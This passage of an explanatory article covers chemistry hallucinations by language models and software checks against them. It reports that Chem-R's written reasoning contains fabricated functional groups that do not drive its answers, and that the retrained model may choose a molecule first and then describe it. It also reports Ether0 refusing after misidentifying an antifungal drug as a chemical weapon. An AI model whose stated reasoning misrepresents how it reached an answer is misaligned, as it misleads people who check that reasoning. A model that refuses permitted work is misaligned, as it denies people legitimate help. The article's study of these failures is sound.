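Swapping two letters of ethanol's SMILES gives a different substance.

| | Ethanol | Dimethyl ether |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | `CCO` | `COC` |
| Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Formula | C2H6O | C2H6O |
| Molar mass | 46.07 g/mol | 46.07 g/mol |
| Boiling point | 78 °C | −24 °C |

Suppose a model recommends ethanol, a liquid at room temperature, as a solvent but gives its structure as `COC`, which is dimethyl ether, a flammable gas. The string is valid, and its formula and mass match ethanol's, so the formula comparison that exposed the wrong registry number in the aspirin record can't detect this error.

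To catch the error, a program has to convert the name to a structure and compare the two structures. Software can convert systematic names by rule, but trade names and many traditional names need a database. Comparing the raw strings would flag some correct answers as errors, because `CCO` and `OCC` both represent ethanol. RDKit avoids this by rewriting both strings in a standard form called canonical SMILES.

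Newer models still produce many molecules that are valid and wrong. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models on eight tasks. To measure how close a generated molecule was to the right one, they broke both into small fragments and calculated the Tanimoto similarity,

*T* = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of fragments in the two molecules and *c* is the number they share. Two molecules with 20 fragments each, 15 of them shared, score 15/25, or 0.6. GPT-5.4-Mini's SMILES were valid 91.6% of the time, but their average similarity to the right molecule was 0.61. For ChemDFM-R, a model trained for chemistry, the figures were 97.6% and 0.68.

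The notation used for a molecule affects how often a model is right. Raja and colleagues wrote the same molecules in nine notations, including systematic names and CML, a format that lists every atom and bond. When GPT-5.4-Mini counted the places where a molecule can form hydrogen bonds, its accuracy was 81% with SMILES and 98% with CML. Most of the general-purpose models did best with systematic names when generating a molecule from a description. Since software can translate between notations, a developer can easily use the best one for each task. Switching notations doesn't suit every model, however. ChemDFM-R did very well with SMILES but produced no valid molecules in CML.

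### Errors in descriptions of molecules

Models also describe molecules in prose, which a program can check only after identifying the claims in it. *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected descriptions of 525 molecules by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chemists marked 1,193 errors in the descriptions, and at least two experts checked each case.

| Type of error | Share | What could settle it |
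|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional group (a cluster of atoms with typical behaviour, such as an acid group) | 26.6% | A search of the structure |
| Wrong class of compound | 25.4% | Often a search, sometimes a classification database |
| Wrong parent compound | 18.4% | Usually a database |
| Wrong count of atoms or units | 12.7% | Counting |
| Wrong arrangement in space | 9.3% | A calculation from the structure |
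| Wrong position number | 7.5% | Converting the name to a structure |

The last column is an assessment of what existing software can do and is not part of the study. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models could find the errors, and the models did poorly. The best, Grok-3, reached an F1 of 66.6% at naming the types of error in a description. Every description in the test contained errors, so this figure doesn't measure how often Grok-3 would report errors in a correct one. The models did worse at explaining errors and worse still at correcting them. No model's corrections matched the experts' more than 12.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o.

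GPT-4o did worst on the errors that look easiest for software, with an F1 of 12.7% for wrong counts and 7.9% for wrong position numbers. All these models are now well out of date, and their successors have probably improved. But there is little reason to have any language model count carbon atoms when RDKit does it without error. The model would instead turn the sentence into a claim that RDKit can test.

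CHARM is an attempt to score such descriptions automatically. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Large Molecular Language Model via Relation-aware Multimodal Collaboration*, define it as

CHARM = hallucinated entities / all entities mentioned,

where a separate program picks out the entities, such as names of compounds. A companion score, RCHARM, gives the share of entities in a reference description that the model left out. GPT-4o's CHARM score was 99.0%, which would mean that practically everything it mentioned was wrong. The best score, 58.5%, belonged to CoLLaMo, the model that Park and colleagues built.

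These figures are hard to accept as rates of false claims. Showing GPT-4o a few example descriptions lowered its score from 99.0% to 74.0%. The examples can hardly have taught it much chemistry, but they did show it what a reference description usually mentions. The paper counts an entity as hallucinated if it is incorrect or not grounded in the molecule, but doesn't explain how the program determines this. If the program looks for the entity in the reference description, a true statement that the reference omits counts as a hallucination. CHARM may still be useful for ranking models that write in the same style.

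### Right answers with invented reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a chemist might read it to decide whether to trust the result. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked such reasoning in four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Their program finds each mention of a functional group and uses RDKit to search for that group in the relevant molecules. It counts a claim as fabricated only if the group is missing from the question, the model's answer and any reference answer.

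One of the models, Chem-R, gave exactly the right molecule for 41% of 3,300 descriptions. In about 31% of those correct cases, its reasoning contained at least one fabricated group. In one case, its reasoning included nitrogen atoms, but it then gave the correct molecule, which has none. Fabrication was almost equally common with right and wrong answers, with a correlation below 0.02. This comparison slightly undercounts fabrication in wrong answers, because a claim that fits the model's own wrong molecule counts as grounded.

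To find out how false reasoning can lead to correct answers, Li and colleagues altered either the question or the model's reasoning and let the model finish. Among 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly, changing a functional group in the reasoning made 5% of the answers wrong, while changing it in the question made 41% wrong. The model was mostly working from the question and made little use of what it had written about functional groups. It made more use of the SMILES fragments that it often writes in its reasoning. Where these appeared, replacing them with a different valid structure made 11% of the correct answers wrong, twice the effect of changing the group names in the same answers.

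This helps explain why Raja and colleagues found the seemingly opposite result, that reasoning models hallucinate less. The hallucination rate was 16.2% for the reasoning version of OLMo and 31.2% for the ordinary version. For ChemDFM, the rates were 3.8% and 8.8%. Raja and colleagues judged the final molecule, while Li and colleagues judged the explanation leading up to it. Having room to sketch a structure can improve the molecule even if the accompanying prose is unreliable.

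The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models also rests on little evidence. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged outputs for only ten descriptions. The percentages look like fractions of 80 outputs per model. If so, ChemDFM improved from seven hallucinations to three. The judge's hallucination category was also broad enough to include a string of only Cs, which no chemist would believe, and a refusal by Ether0, which had misidentified an antifungal drug as a chemical weapon.

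Li and colleagues then used their check to train Chem-R further, rewarding a correct answer only if the reasoning contained no fabricated group. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that a formal check can reduce hallucination as well as detect it. However, the retrained model wrote out the complete answer in the middle of its reasoning more often (22% of cases, up from 14%). It may have learned to choose a molecule early and then describe it, in which case the description is true but is no longer a reason for the answer.

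The check also covers only the groups and phrasings in its library, and it mostly misses arguments about why a reaction happens. In an audit, a chemist confirmed 249 of 257 claims the program had extracted, but nobody counted the claims it had missed.

### What the structure does not settle

Every check so far works from the structure. Many of the claims that chemists care about most depend on something else.

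| Claim | What software can confirm | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| "The reaction gives ethyl acetate in 92% yield" | The atoms balance, and 92 is between 0 and 100 | The yield |
| "This compound is safe to swallow" | The compound could exist | Its toxicity |
| "It melts at 153 °C" | The unit and a plausible range | The melting point |
| "These four steps produce the drug" | Each step conserves atoms | Whether any of the steps works |

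Conserving atoms is a weak test of a synthesis, because an equation can balance even if the reaction doesn't work. CO2 + 2 H2O → CH4 + 2 O2 balances, but it is the combustion of methane in reverse, and simply mixing carbon dioxide with water does not produce methane. Even a reaction that does work can give a yield of 90% in one solvent and almost nothing in another. Toxicity is just as hard to read from the notation. Methanol, written `CO` in SMILES, has only one carbon fewer than ethanol, but a small glass of it can blind or kill.

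Raja and colleagues left out toxicity and solubility because measuring them takes laboratory tests, and asked models only for properties that RDKit can calculate. This makes marking easy and consistent. But one of those properties, LogP, describes how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water, and RDKit only estimates it with a formula, so an answer that matches RDKit's may still differ from the measured value.

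For known substances, a database of measurements can fill much of the gap. A program can look up aspirin's melting point and reject a claimed value of 153 °C. No database covers new molecules, which are the reason for using a generative model, so someone has to make the compound and measure it.

### The argument from AlphaFold and GenCast

The philosopher Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that science can tolerate generative models that hallucinate. The errors to worry about are "corrosive" ones, which change a scientist's conclusions and which nobody knows how to anticipate. If scientists know where a model tends to go wrong, they can allow for it. By this definition, fabricated references are now only mildly corrosive, since everyone knows to look them up, while an invented yield is much more corrosive.

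Rathkopf cites an experiment on artificial data in which discarding outputs that looked unlike the training data removed 95% of hallucinations. In real research, such a filter would also remove discoveries, because a new kind of structure is unlike the training data too. Rathkopf therefore relies on two other defences, with two models as examples.

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. It starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. Its developers acknowledge that it can produce plausible structure in regions of a protein that have none.

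The first defence is to build theory into training. Rathkopf writes that AlphaFold 3's training penalises overlapping atoms and impossible bond lengths, and that GenCast's penalises breaches of physical law. This is the weaker half of the argument, because AlphaFold 2 used such penalties but the developers of AlphaFold 3 reported that their new method let them drop the penalties. For GenCast, Rathkopf cites a 2021 review, which is three years older than the model. Theory does enter through the training data. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment, and GenCast from a record of past weather reconstructed partly with physical models.

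The second defence is to screen outputs by confidence. AlphaFold gives each part of a protein a score for how accurate its predicted position is likely to be, and draws doubtful stretches as loose strands that a biologist knows not to rely on. GenCast makes many forecasts from different random starting points. Where they disagree, the forecast is uncertain. To test whether the disagreement is a fair guide, forecasters use the ratio

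spread of the forecasts / typical error of their average.

A value near 1 means that the forecasts differ from one another about as much as they should, and GenCast's value stayed close to 1 over a range of forecast lengths.

A good ratio doesn't prove that each forecast is physically sound. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, compared a year of GenCast's forecasts with those of two conventional systems. The researchers asked what a hallucination would look like in a weather forecast and whether the usual scores would detect it. The title suggests that a forecast can score well without getting the physics right.

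Confidence screening works for AlphaFold because its developers could train the score against a large number of measured structures. Weather forecasts are even easier to check, because the actual weather is observed within days. Text has no comparable supply of known answers to check against. The nearest equivalent to GenCast's many forecasts is to sample a model's answer repeatedly, but this misses any error the model makes every time. It also helped little with chemical reasoning. Semantic entropy hardly varied across the models that Li and colleagues tested, although the amount of hallucination differed several-fold. A conformal filter can supply a calibrated threshold, but only after people have labelled answers to similar questions.

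Rathkopf does not claim that the argument covers chatbots, and leaves open whether general-purpose models could become reliable in the same way. The paper mentions a system in which language models propose and criticise hypotheses, specialised programs such as AlphaFold make the predictions, and people run the experiments. Rathkopf concludes that generative models gain legitimacy in science when theory constrains them.

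The argument applies to text roughly as far as that condition holds. Chemists know the rules of molecular structure thoroughly, and retraining Chem-R in effect applied theory-guided training to prose. The approach already works for claims about which groups a molecule contains, but for claims about a new compound's toxicity there is as yet no theory to train on and no measurement to calibrate a score against.
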